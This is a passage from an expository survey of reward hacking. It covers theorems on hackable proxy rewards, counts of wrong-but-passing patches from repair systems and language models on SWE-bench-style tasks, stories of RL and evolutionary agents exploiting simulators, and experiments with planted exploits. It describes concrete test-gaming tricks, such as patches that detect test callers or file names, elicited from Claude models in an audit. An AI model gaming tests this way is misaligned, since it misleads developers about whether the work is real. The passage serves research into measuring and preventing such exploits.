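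Their main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning roughly that one can adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and, trivially, those that give every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. If the weights in two such sums differ by more than scale, some small adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. The theorem also applies to the set of policies that score nearly the maximum and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets.

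A useful unhackable proxy does exist when the list of policies is finite, as the second cleaning proxy illustrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to this theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line.

The same paper proves a similar result for simulators and learned models of the world, where the reward is correct but the model wrongly predicts what actions lead to. Any set of policies that contains an open set will include two policies whose order in the model is the reverse of their order in reality, unless the model's whole ranking matches the real one or every policy has the same value in one of them. The earlier proof does not work here because expected reward is not a simple weighted sum of the model's predicted probabilities. The new proof compares slopes. Either some small change of policy improves the outcome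 in the model and worsens it in reality, or the slopes agree everywhere and so do the rankings. In the earlier result, certain conditions make it possible to avoid such reversals on a finite list of policies, but those conditions are not sufficient for learned models.

Neither theorem requires the reversal to be large. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also asks when a model and reality can disagree by more than a margin ε in both directions. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any single step (in total variation distance), and let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1. No such disagreement is possible if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most:

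½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With an error of 1% and a margin of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, or 10 by the simpler approximation √(ε/δ). Under that approximation, a horizon ten times as long allows a hundred times as much disagreement. The bound holds for every optimizer, however strong, so it is one of the few results here that let a designer rule out a serious exploit without knowing how the search works.

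The theorems alone are of little help in predicting whether an optimizer will reach an exploit. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path an optimizer takes and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Two policies can satisfy the definition of hackability even if neither would ever occur in training. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could, in principle, solve climate change. That behaviour would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, so it makes the pair of rewards hackable, but no one needs to worry that training will lead the robot away from it.

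Knowing that an exploit exists also doesn't help us decide between the rival explanations. Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, for weak and strong optimizers alike, so hackability cannot explain why some environments produce many exploits and others few. In the landscape of 100 positions, an isolated spike makes the proxy hackable just as broad peaks do, although the hill-climber seldom reaches the spike. Skalse and colleagues propose that future work weight hackability by the probability that an optimizer encounters a given sequence of policies. Such a measure would have to account for the optimizer, its starting point and the slopes around that point.

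## Counts of wrong answers that pass in program repair and coding environments

Automatic program repair is one of the few fields where researchers have counted exploits. A repair system starts with a program that has a known bug and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of that bug. It generates candidate *patches* (small edits to the code), tests each patched program and keeps any patch that passes every test. The test suite supplies the proxy reward, but the designer wants a program that also works on inputs outside the suite. A wrong patch that passes every test is therefore an exploit, even if it looks like an honest mistake, and the flaw in the proxy is whatever the tests fail to check.

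### Repairs that deleted the feature

GenProg, a system first published in 2009, evolves its patches. It makes random edits that delete, copy or move existing code, scores each variant by the number of tests it passes, and edits the best-scoring variants again. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), written by one of GenProg's creators, describes some of its early failures. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another case, the tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted answers, and GenProg's patch deleted the file and output nothing. In a third case, a web server had a security hole in the feature that accepts data from visitors, and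 GenProg removed the feature when it had five tests to pass. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked GenProg's patches systematically, and their results were less encouraging than the successful repairs that Lehman and colleagues reported. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* re-examined 414 patches that GenProg's developers had reported on a benchmark of 105 defects. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests. The rest had passed mainly because the test scripts checked the program's exit status and not its output. Of the 110, five were correct, and 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function.

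Deleting a feature makes a program pass its tests when the only test that exercises the feature is the one that fails. In the image library libtiff, for example, the bug was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability that an attacker could use to run code remotely.

Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It forces a branch to go one way, inserts an early return or deletes a statement. It tries candidates in a fixed order, starting with the code most likely to be at fault, and had about 700 to 1,700 candidates for each defect it patched. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects, and correct patches for three of them. GenProg had found passing patches for 18 defects and correct ones for two, while a third system, AE, had found passing patches for 27 and correct ones for three. Kali is a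 very weak optimizer because it doesn't use failed candidates to guide its search, yet it found exploits for about a quarter of the defects.

GenProg's evolutionary search may not have been much stronger than random search. Most defects in the benchmark had one failing test, so the unpatched program already scored one test short of the maximum, and no partial repair could score in between. Qi and colleagues describe this as having "no smooth gradient" to follow. In *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair* (2014), Qi, Mao and colleagues replaced the evolutionary search with a random one, and it needed fewer trials on 23 of 24 bugs. Both systems used the test scripts that let wrong output through, so the comparison covers only how readily each found patches the scripts accept, whether or not they were correct. It still suggests that exploits here were common enough to find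 by chance, so the premise that a slope leads the search to them is unnecessary.

GenProg's limited search also contributed. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced wrong patches. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those, it found no patches. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's contained only three of those patches. When a search space doesn't include the intended solution, the search can find only an exploit or nothing, however few exploits there are.

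GenProg's creators dispute how much harm such patches do. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recall a patch that closed a vulnerability in a web server's PHP software but disabled single-character replacement in text. They replayed 12,000 logged requests, and the share whose output changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also think that comparing patches with the developer's own fix is too strict a standard. But they concede that tests are always a partial specification, which some program can satisfy without doing what the developer wanted. The studies they cite suggest that passing patches are so common because about 30% of random edits to source code do not harm a program's behaviour.

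### Long and Rinard's count

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) gives the fullest count. It covers 69 defects in eight open-source programs, from the same benchmark with 36 entries removed because they were deliberate changes, not bugs. It studies two more capable repair systems, SPR and Prophet, which generate the same patches, such as adding a condition to an if-statement or replacing one variable with another, but try them in different orders. SPR orders them by hand-written rules, and Prophet uses a statistical model trained on successful human patches.

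Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces for each of 69 defects, or 1,104 in total. They let the systems edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements most likely to be at fault, with or without a wider range of conditions, and with or without a wider range of replacement expressions. For 45 defects, no space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one correct patch. The most correct patches in any space was four.

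They then ran both systems on every space for those 24 defects, for up to 12 hours per run, and recorded each patch that passed. In most of the programs, wrong patches that passed were typically hundreds to a thousand times more common than correct ones. In php, the PHP language interpreter, they were only tens of times more common. php's suite had 8,471 tests, and the next largest had 773.

The table gives totals for Prophet in its standard search space (200 statements) and its widest one (2,000 statements and both extensions).

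| Prophet's results | Other programs, standard | Other programs, widest | php, standard | php, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch in the space | 6 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Passing patches found in 12 hours | 2,564 | 7,919 | 285 | 183 |
| Correct patches among them | 7 | 5 | 18 | 6 |
| Defects where the first passing patch was correct | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

These totals support the premise that many behaviours can exploit a flaw. In the standard space, 99.7% of the passing patches outside php were wrong, as were 94% of those in php. The totals probably understate the problem, because Long and Rinard counted passing patches only for defects where a correct patch was available. For the other 45 defects, any passing patch would have been wrong.

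The php column also supports the reply that better tests reduce the share of passing patches that are wrong. Php had about 15 wrong patches for each correct one, compared with about 365 in the other programs. The difference for a typical defect is larger than the pooled percentages suggest, because a few defects with many passing patches dominate the totals. Long and Rinard calculated that a developer who read up to ten passing patches per defect, in random order, could expect to find a correct patch for about 10 of the 13 php defects that had one, but for only about two of the six such defects in other programs. For three php defects, every passing patch was correct.

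Long and Rinard attribute this difference to the test suite. That is plausible, but php is a single program and may differ in other ways. Its tests were far from complete, and for several php defects, wrong patches still outnumbered correct ones by a factor of ten to a hundred. Long and Rinard add that comprehensive tests are widely considered infeasible for realistic software.

#### Why richer search spaces produced fewer correct repairs

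Moving from Prophet's standard search space to its widest raised the number of defects with a correct patch available from 19 to 24, but the number for which the first passing patch was correct fell from 15 to six. In the widest space, a wrong patch passed first for 11 of the 24 defects, and for the other seven the 12-hour limit expired before any patch passed.

The larger space caused both kinds of failure. It contained more candidates, which took more time to test, and the additional candidates included many more wrong patches that pass than correct ones. The search time stayed the same, so adding possible behaviours doesn't necessarily make an optimizer stronger in the sense of covering more of the space. It did change whether the search was likely to find a correct patch or a wrong one that passes first.

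In the standard space, better knowledge of where to look led to correct patches more often. Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 defects and SPR's for 11, although the tests and candidates were identical. This counts against the claim that the environment matters more than the optimizer, because changing only the optimizer changed how often the search ended on an exploit. The advantage disappeared in the widest space, where the first passing patch was correct for six defects with Prophet and seven with SPR.

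### Audits of tasks for language models

Coding tasks for language models work the same way, with the model in place of the patch generator. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened, a model receives a software project and a bug report. Its patch counts as correct if the project passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write wrong patches and counted the tasks that accepted at least one. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the bug report, the tests it had to pass and the first 30 lines of the *reference fix*, the developers' own patch. For each task, it proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem. Of the 127 patches, 25 passed. These covered 14 of the 49 tasks, so the first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported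 a rate of about 28.6%. The November version compares each passing patch with the reference fix, by text and by running both on the same inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches matched the reference fix, so the corrected rate is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

The exploits were often crude. One patch checked which functions had called it and skipped the fix for the two that belonged to the tests. Another checked for the exact file names used in a test.

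The sample is a weak basis for a general rate. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in dataset order, which come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and dropped one whose reference fix did not work in the test setup. Rajan also drew 20 tasks at random from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Of the 16 that were usable, a wrong patch passed on between two and four. The count is a range because the stored files were too incomplete to check two of the cases.

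The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 SWE-bench tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. This supports the view that the attacker's strength determines whether exploits are found, since the tests were the same. Without the excerpt from the reference fix, the average fell to 32.0%. A patch that differs from the reference may be a legitimate alternative, so a stricter count includes only differences on inputs described in the bug report. By that count, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt.

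Hiding the excerpt also led Sonnet 5.5 to offer some real fixes as exploits. They made up 28 of its 91 passing exploit attempts in those runs. Rajan suggests that a small fix is also the shortest patch that passes, although the model may have memorised some of the fixes. Either way, exploits are not always simpler than the intended solution, which the argument from simplicity requires them to be.

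Rajan repeated the attack with Sonnet 5.5 on several benchmarks released in 2026, giving it one attempt per task without the tests and one with them. It found exploits on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Sonnet 5.5's exploit rate therefore varied about sevenfold across these benchmarks, while the two attackers' rates on SWE-bench Verified differed by a factor of 2.6. The strong conclusion predicts this pattern, but the comparison is rough because the benchmarks contain different kinds of task and two versions of Claude cover only a small part of the range of optimizers.

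SWE-bench Pro V2's developers had already repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, or 66% (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). The defects included instructions that contradicted the tests and tests that demanded unstated behaviour, as well as tests that checked too little, so the 66% is not an exploit rate.

Other audits start from patches that models submitted as genuine solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 submissions that had passed the old ones. SWE-ABS first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the reference fix.

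Wrong patches have also reached training data. Rajan examined patches from a public dataset used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The builders kept an attempt if its patch passed the tests. Among 873 patches that differed in text from the reference fix, 169 behaved differently from it on a case described in the bug report. A language model labeled 60 of those 169 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), and a second model's review gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The corresponding rate in R2E-Gym's training data was 5.4%, and no person checked these labels.

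#### Correct patches that fail

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, counted both tests that accept wrong fixes and tests that reject correct ones in SWE-Gym, another training collection. Two language models reviewed each test, and a suspected error counted only if running a patch confirmed it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected some correct fixes. In one task, the tests required a second feature that the bug report did not mention. Out of 40 attempts, 30 made the requested change and received no reward, and the only attempt that received a reward went beyond the request.

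Tests that reject correct fixes make exploits a larger share of successes, even if exploits become no more common, because fewer intended solutions score well. Among tasks that a nine-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that looks too hard for the model may therefore offer no reward for the intended behaviour. On Prime Intellect's account, exploits spread under that condition.

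To count wrong patches that pass, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight attempts from the same model on each task that had survived this audit, which gave 1,854 distinct passing patches. At least 26.1% were wrong, meaning that a script showed the patch broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% were undetermined. Wrong patches made up 19% to 36% of passing patches at every difficulty level.

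### What each count measures

Several of these studies report the share of passing patches that were wrong, but the patches came from very different sources.

| Source of the passing patches | Number checked | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet's standard search space, except php | 2,564 | 99.7% |
| Prophet's standard search space, php | 285 | 94% |
| GenProg | 110 | 95% |
| Model submissions to SWE-bench Verified, retested by SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 20% |
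| Nine-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym | 1,854 | 26% to 63% |
| Training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B | 873 | 6.4% to 10.5% |

Wrong patches are much rarer among those that language models write. One likely reason is that a model trained on many human fixes writes similar code far more often than it deletes a feature at random. Density among enumerated patches is therefore a poor guide to density among the patches a trained model writes. The table can't isolate this effect because the tests and checking methods also differ.

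The share of passing patches judged wrong can depend heavily on how they are checked. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. To be confirmed as wrong, a patch had to differ in behaviour on a stated requirement, and several model reviews had to agree. Rajan also cites TestJack, a project that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. TestJack used different models and attempts, and a looser rule that rejects an attempt if it fails a new test that the reference fix passes.

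The share of tasks with an exploit can be much higher than the share of attempts that are exploits. In SWE-Gym, 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch (52%) had at least one wrong patch that passed, twice the 26% share among patches. If every task in a collection accepted one exploit that the model produced once in a thousand attempts, all of the tasks would be exploitable but only 0.1% of attempts would be exploits. The share of tasks with a known exploit also grows with the number of attempts, as in the formula for blind search. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on 28 or 29 of the SWE-bench tasks in each of three runs, and on 35 across all three.

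A high share of exploitable tasks also doesn't show that models exploit them when nobody asks them to. Across 134 public submissions, Rajan found that the solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of the gap arose because a model could pass these tasks at all, but a smaller difference remained when Rajan compared them with other passable tasks.

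An exploit's starting rate is its share of all attempts, including failures. Zhang and colleagues report enough to estimate this roughly. About half of the model's attempts passed, and at least 26% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, so about one attempt in eight was an exploit before training began. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would usually contain at least one exploit.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote stricter tests for 143 tasks and used them to recheck patches from training runs that had rewarded only passing the original tests. The stricter tests rejected about 19% of the patches that passed the original tests, and this share held throughout the 80 steps of training. As in the earlier experiment with naturally leaky test suites, reinforcement did not make this kind of exploit noticeably more common.

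## Exploits found by evolution and game-playing agents

The evidence on exploits in simulated worlds and games consists of stories, and nobody has counted these exploits the way researchers have counted wrong patches. Most of the stories are in two collections. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues extended the search to the rest of machine learning and published 26 stories, 16 of them newly documented. Some of the stories in both collections are about welcome discoveries. The ones relevant to weak optimizers show how simple the search was and whether reward rose on the way to the exploit.

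### Cases with a visible slope

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with joints controlled by simple neural networks. On land, a creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving for longer.

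A rough calculation shows why evolution could gain speed by gradually increasing height. If a rigid pole of height *h* topples around its foot, its centre of mass ends up *h*/2 to one side. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of *h*/20, so every small increase in height adds a little speed. Early changes toward walking probably helped less, since a leg adds little speed until its joints push in a coordinated order.

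Sims's swimmers exploited a flaw in the simulator rather than in the scoring. The simulator calculated motion by the Euler method, which treats velocity as constant within each short time step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could build up when a body part moved fast. Some creatures gained energy from these errors by twitching small body parts quickly, and swam at unrealistic speeds. A slightly faster twitch would usually have produced a slightly larger error and therefore a better score.

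The best-documented slope comes from an experiment with a physical circuit, because the researchers built the slope on purpose. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell evolved the switch settings that connected transistors on a circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles per second, but they left out the capacitors that normally set the timing. Dharna and colleagues recount that the score rewarded closeness to the target frequency, steadiness, and any measurable output, even noise. Rewarding noise gave evolution something to improve from the start.

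It also rewarded amplifiers. One circuit used tracks on the board as an antenna, picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. Each measurement lasted two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency. The radio signal was stable enough over that time to earn a near-perfect score, although its frequency fluctuated rapidly when viewed on an oscilloscope.

Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), a short blog item, quotes Bird's guess that "one sudden key mutation" let the circuit receive radio frequencies. If he is right, rising reward led evolution only as far as amplifiers, and a lucky mutation then turned the circuit into a radio receiver.

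OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous case from reinforcement learning, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing browser game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in a wide circle to hit them each time. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

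The boat could plausibly have learned to circle in small steps, because each hit earned points separately. Turning back for one more target would have gained a little, and better timing would have gained a little more. OpenAI's post doesn't give the algorithm or the length of training, and OpenAI published no learning curve, so it is unknown when the circling began or what the boat did before it.

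Dharna and colleagues say the agent would "likely not" have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. They report no experiment, but their view fits the game's scoring. The same scoring rule might have been harmless on another track, so the flaw lay in the combination of rule and layout. CoastRunners is weaker evidence about optimizer strength. Circling earned more than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so an exhaustive search would also have chosen it over racing.

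Peter Whidden trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play Pokémon Red by rewarding it for seeing new things. At every step, the program compared a shrunken copy of the screen with a store of earlier ones and gave a reward if none was similar. The agent soon left its starting room and went outside, as Whidden had hoped. The same reward then led it to an exploit. It stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept combining into screens that counted as new, so it could always earn a little more reward by staying a little longer.

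Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The trap required a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that saw raw pixels. According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent that detected only whether flowers were present would not have fallen into this trap, though it might have found another source of novelty.

### Cases where the path is unclear

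*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A learned controller commands each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI commands the other. The published controllers were small recurrent networks (networks with a memory of earlier steps), and each training run took 8 to 16 hours on consumer graphics cards. The early runs that produced exploits may have used other settings.

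Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments and the team thought training was going as planned. When the team looked at the behaviour, they saw the units running outside the area where the learned controllers commanded them. There, the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle competently.

These experiments used no reward shaping, so walking towards the boundary presumably earned no reward by itself. Teams could have first won this way by chance, since in the published set-up all actions are random when training begins, and the random share falls to 5% over 50,000 steps. If a few teams wandered out and won, training could have amplified that behaviour as it does a rare exploit in a language model. This explanation depends on how often random movement took a team across the boundary, which Foerster does not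 report.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The seekers eventually learned to "box surf", which meant bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

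Box surfing is a poor example of what a weak optimizer can do, because it emerged after several rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. Pushing a box up to a ramp earns a seeker nothing unless it completes the remaining steps, but the seekers had already learned to use ramps to get over walls, so they did not have to discover the whole sequence at once. The exploit was also worth little until the hiders had learned to build shelters, so any reward gradient towards it appeared during training, as the opponents changed.

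In other cases, the search may not have needed a reward slope to follow. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded zero force and therefore no stress on the aircraft or pilot. A force just below the overflow point should have scored terribly, so the reward near the exploit probably sloped away from it. The exploit's early appearance suggests that many random controllers braked hard enough to trigger the overflow by chance. GenProg's wrong patches also seem to have been common enough for a random search to find.

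In a student competition at the University of Texas, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares at enormous distances, and it won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed. Presumably any sufficiently distant square would have worked, so the exploit filled a large part of the space of opening moves.

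Only one story directly compares how much of the search space two solutions occupied, and neither solution is an exploit. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the wiring of two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. Many robots spun their way there instead of steering smoothly like the textbook design. Analysis showed that the spinning solutions took up an extremely large part of the space of possible wirings, while the textbook solution, which requires a delicate balance, took up a tiny part.

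Evolution can also reach a solution through mutations that lower the score. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved small programs that were rewarded for determining whether two numbers were equal. About half of the populations evolved this function, and the researchers traced the line of descent in each. In several cases, the line included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half, and these set up later mutations that completed the function. Anyone who saw only the first and last programs could easily have assumed that fitness rose steadily. The function was an intended goal, but the same mistake is possible with an exploit whose history nobody traced.

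### What followed the repairs

The StarCraft agents found a second exploit, this one with an obvious reward gradient leading to it. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, which some units regrow when left alone. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that instead of killing these units, the agents repeatedly depleted their shields and let them recover.

The published reward gives one point per point of damage, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, scaled down so that the maximum total is about 20. Future rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay. Just before victory, waiting one more step therefore reduces the value of the winning bonus by about two points, and shooting regrown shields is worthwhile only if it earns more than that. Samvelyan does not say whether the reward included such a large bonus when the agents found the exploit. *SMAClite*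 (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, notes that total reward in the original can still exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate, so part of the loophole seems to remain.

The order of events is uncertain. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents left the battlefield after the designers had patched the shield exploit. But Foerster recalls the agents leaving in the first experiments, before any reward shaping, and farming shields requires a shaping reward for damage. If Foerster's memory is right, the team first changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could not intervene, and the shield exploit appeared once they added a reward to help the agents learn. On either account, the agents found another exploit after the first repair.

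The first hide-and-seek playground had no edges, so the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The teams then played as intended, blocking doorways with boxes and using ramps to climb over walls. Box surfing emerged later, and the hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made the simulator force it out through the outer wall, beyond the seekers' reach.

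Lehman and colleagues report similar sequences from evolution, with mixed endings.

| Goal | First exploit | Repair | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping creatures (Sims) | Hitting two corners of the body together, which triggered a collision bug and launched the creature | Fixing the bug | Physically realistic movement |
| Jumping creatures (Krcah) | A tall tower that never moved | Scoring the height reached by whichever block started lowest | A long pole with a heavy head, which fell over and swung its foot into the air |
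| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Every atom at the same point | Ruling out overlapping atoms | Another physically impossible arrangement |
| Programs that do not evolve to copy themselves faster (Ofria) | Not copying at all when given the test's fixed inputs | Varying the inputs as in normal conditions | Speeding up only at random, so that some fast copiers passed the test |

Krcah's second exploit scored almost ten times as high as the earlier jumps. The physicists who wanted the carbon structures ended the collaboration after the second failure. Charles Ofria eventually succeeded by comparing each program with its ancestors and removing any that copied itself faster than they did.

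If exploits came only from careless construction, each repair should leave fewer of them. Sims's jumpers and the Pokémon agent, which needed one threshold change, fit that prediction. The carbon model and Krcah's poles do not, but two or three repairs are too few to show whether exploits were becoming rarer. Repeated failures may also be overreported, because they make better stories than a bug fixed on the first attempt.

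### Different starting points and different searches

A few stories allow a comparison between optimizers. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft by imitating videos of human players, then improved them with reinforcement learning that rewarded obtaining certain items. If an agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the window before the crafting grid filled, a glitch put the item in its inventory. This earned the reward, but the agent could not use the item. An agent that had learned from the full range of videos used this trick to get crafting tables, and without a real table it never learned to make even a wooden pickaxe.

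Another agent had trained only on the first few minutes of human games, in which players reliably make tables and simple tools. The intended behaviour earned more in the long run because real tools lead to more valuable items. This agent did not adopt the exploit, and the researchers suspected that this was because it already crafted properly so often. This is the clearest example of basins of attraction in either collection, because the glitch was the same for both agents, but their different starting points led one to the exploit and the other to the higher-earning intended behaviour.

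Two examples of isolated exploits suggest opposite conclusions about optimizer strength. In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Their agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the program recorded a success.

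Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues had added a reward based on a language model's judgments of progress, and they speculated that this made the search more powerful, so that it reached rarer parts of the game. This is what we would expect if an optimizer's strength determines whether it finds an exploit.

The arcade game Q\*bert fits that view less easily. A team at the University of Freiburg applied a simple version of a decades-old evolutionary method to the game. It found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second. The platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points, which raised the record for such systems from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The original game's developers had never heard of the bug. The previous record-holders had evidently missed this exploit, so a search that is stronger in general need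 not find every exploit that a weaker one finds.

Very different search methods also find exploits. Dharna and colleagues note that, long after Sims's experiments, reinforcement learning in a two-dimensional simulator produced bodies that used closely related tricks. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of advancing towards the game's goal. If different methods converge on one behaviour, the environment is a more likely explanation than a peculiarity of one optimizer. The collection does not report how many NetHack agents stayed on the early levels, or how many tried and failed to progress.

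### Why the stories give no rate

Sims's creatures, the evolved radio and Feldt's brakes are clear cases of weak optimizers finding exploits, because the searches that produced them had no general knowledge of the world. The agents in CoastRunners and hide-and-seek are less useful evidence, since nothing in their published descriptions indicates that they were weak optimizers.

The evidence for slopes is weaker. Bird and Layzell built a slope into their scoring, and in the Pokémon and shield-farming cases the slope follows from the reward rule. The account of the falling creatures is inferred from the end result, and confirming it would require the scores and body shapes of successive generations.

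We cannot tell from the collections how often weak optimizers find exploits. Both came from calls for stories about surprises, and Dharna and colleagues especially wanted ones that could seem unsafe, so a creature that simply learned to walk would not belong in either. The first collection also drew only on people who work with evolution, so it would be full of simple optimizers even if stronger ones exploited flaws just as often.

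Many exploits also go unrecorded. Lehman and colleagues explain that papers conventionally present the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. Samvelyan and colleagues, for example, describe the reward for damage and the regrowing shields, and explain that they switched off their units' automatic return of fire to limit the influence of the built-in AI, but they mention neither exploit. The stories became public years later, when two of the researchers sent them to Dharna and colleagues.

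Both the number of exploits and the number of experiments are therefore unknown, and the missing cases bias the record in opposite directions. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. Such a survey would supply a denominator, but it would still rely on what researchers noticed and remember.

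## Training language models with planted exploits

An experimenter who plants an exploit knows how many exploits there are and how many training runs took place, two numbers that the stories lack. The experimenter either rewards a behaviour unrelated to the intended task or leaves a known hole in the tests that lets the model earn reward without doing the task. The experimenter then trains a language model by reinforcement learning, usually without mentioning the exploit to it. Because the exploit is known in advance, a program can count how often the model uses it before training and at every step afterwards. A run in which the exploit doesn't spread is therefore as informative as one in which it does.

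### A secret word with a known starting rate

Prime Intellect's secret-word experiments, published in May 2026, are the simplest of this kind. Llama 3.2 1B wrote stories about an ancient forest for 100 training steps, in batches of 128. In each run, a different word earned the hidden reward. The post also advertised free credits for running similar experiments on the company's training service.

The table below gives each word's starting rate and the number of steps until half of the stories contained it. The last two columns give the times predicted by the replicator equation and the GRPO equation from the section on the mathematics of search, scaled so that both match the result for "Forgotten".

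| Word | Starting rate | Steps to reach half | Replicator equation | GRPO equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 63 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 29 | 87 |

The replicator equation predicts the timing exactly for "Midnight" but is far too early for the three rarer words. The GRPO equation is closer for those, though its predictions are too late for "Ocean" and "Copper" and too early for "Tuesday". Rarity therefore delayed these exploits much more than a logarithmic relationship would predict.

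One reason is that the equations leave out sampling noise. If the exploit appears in 0.16% of stories, a batch of 128 has only an 18.5% chance of containing it, so "Tuesday" first appears after about five steps on average. That wait explains only a few of the steps the equations don't account for. The rest may come from later batches that also lacked the word, or from unrelated updates that made it rarer again.

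"Tuesday" also fits badly into a story about an ancient forest. When Prime Intellect rewarded it, nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20, apparently because the model had started writing a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects, so the two words differ in more than their starting rates.

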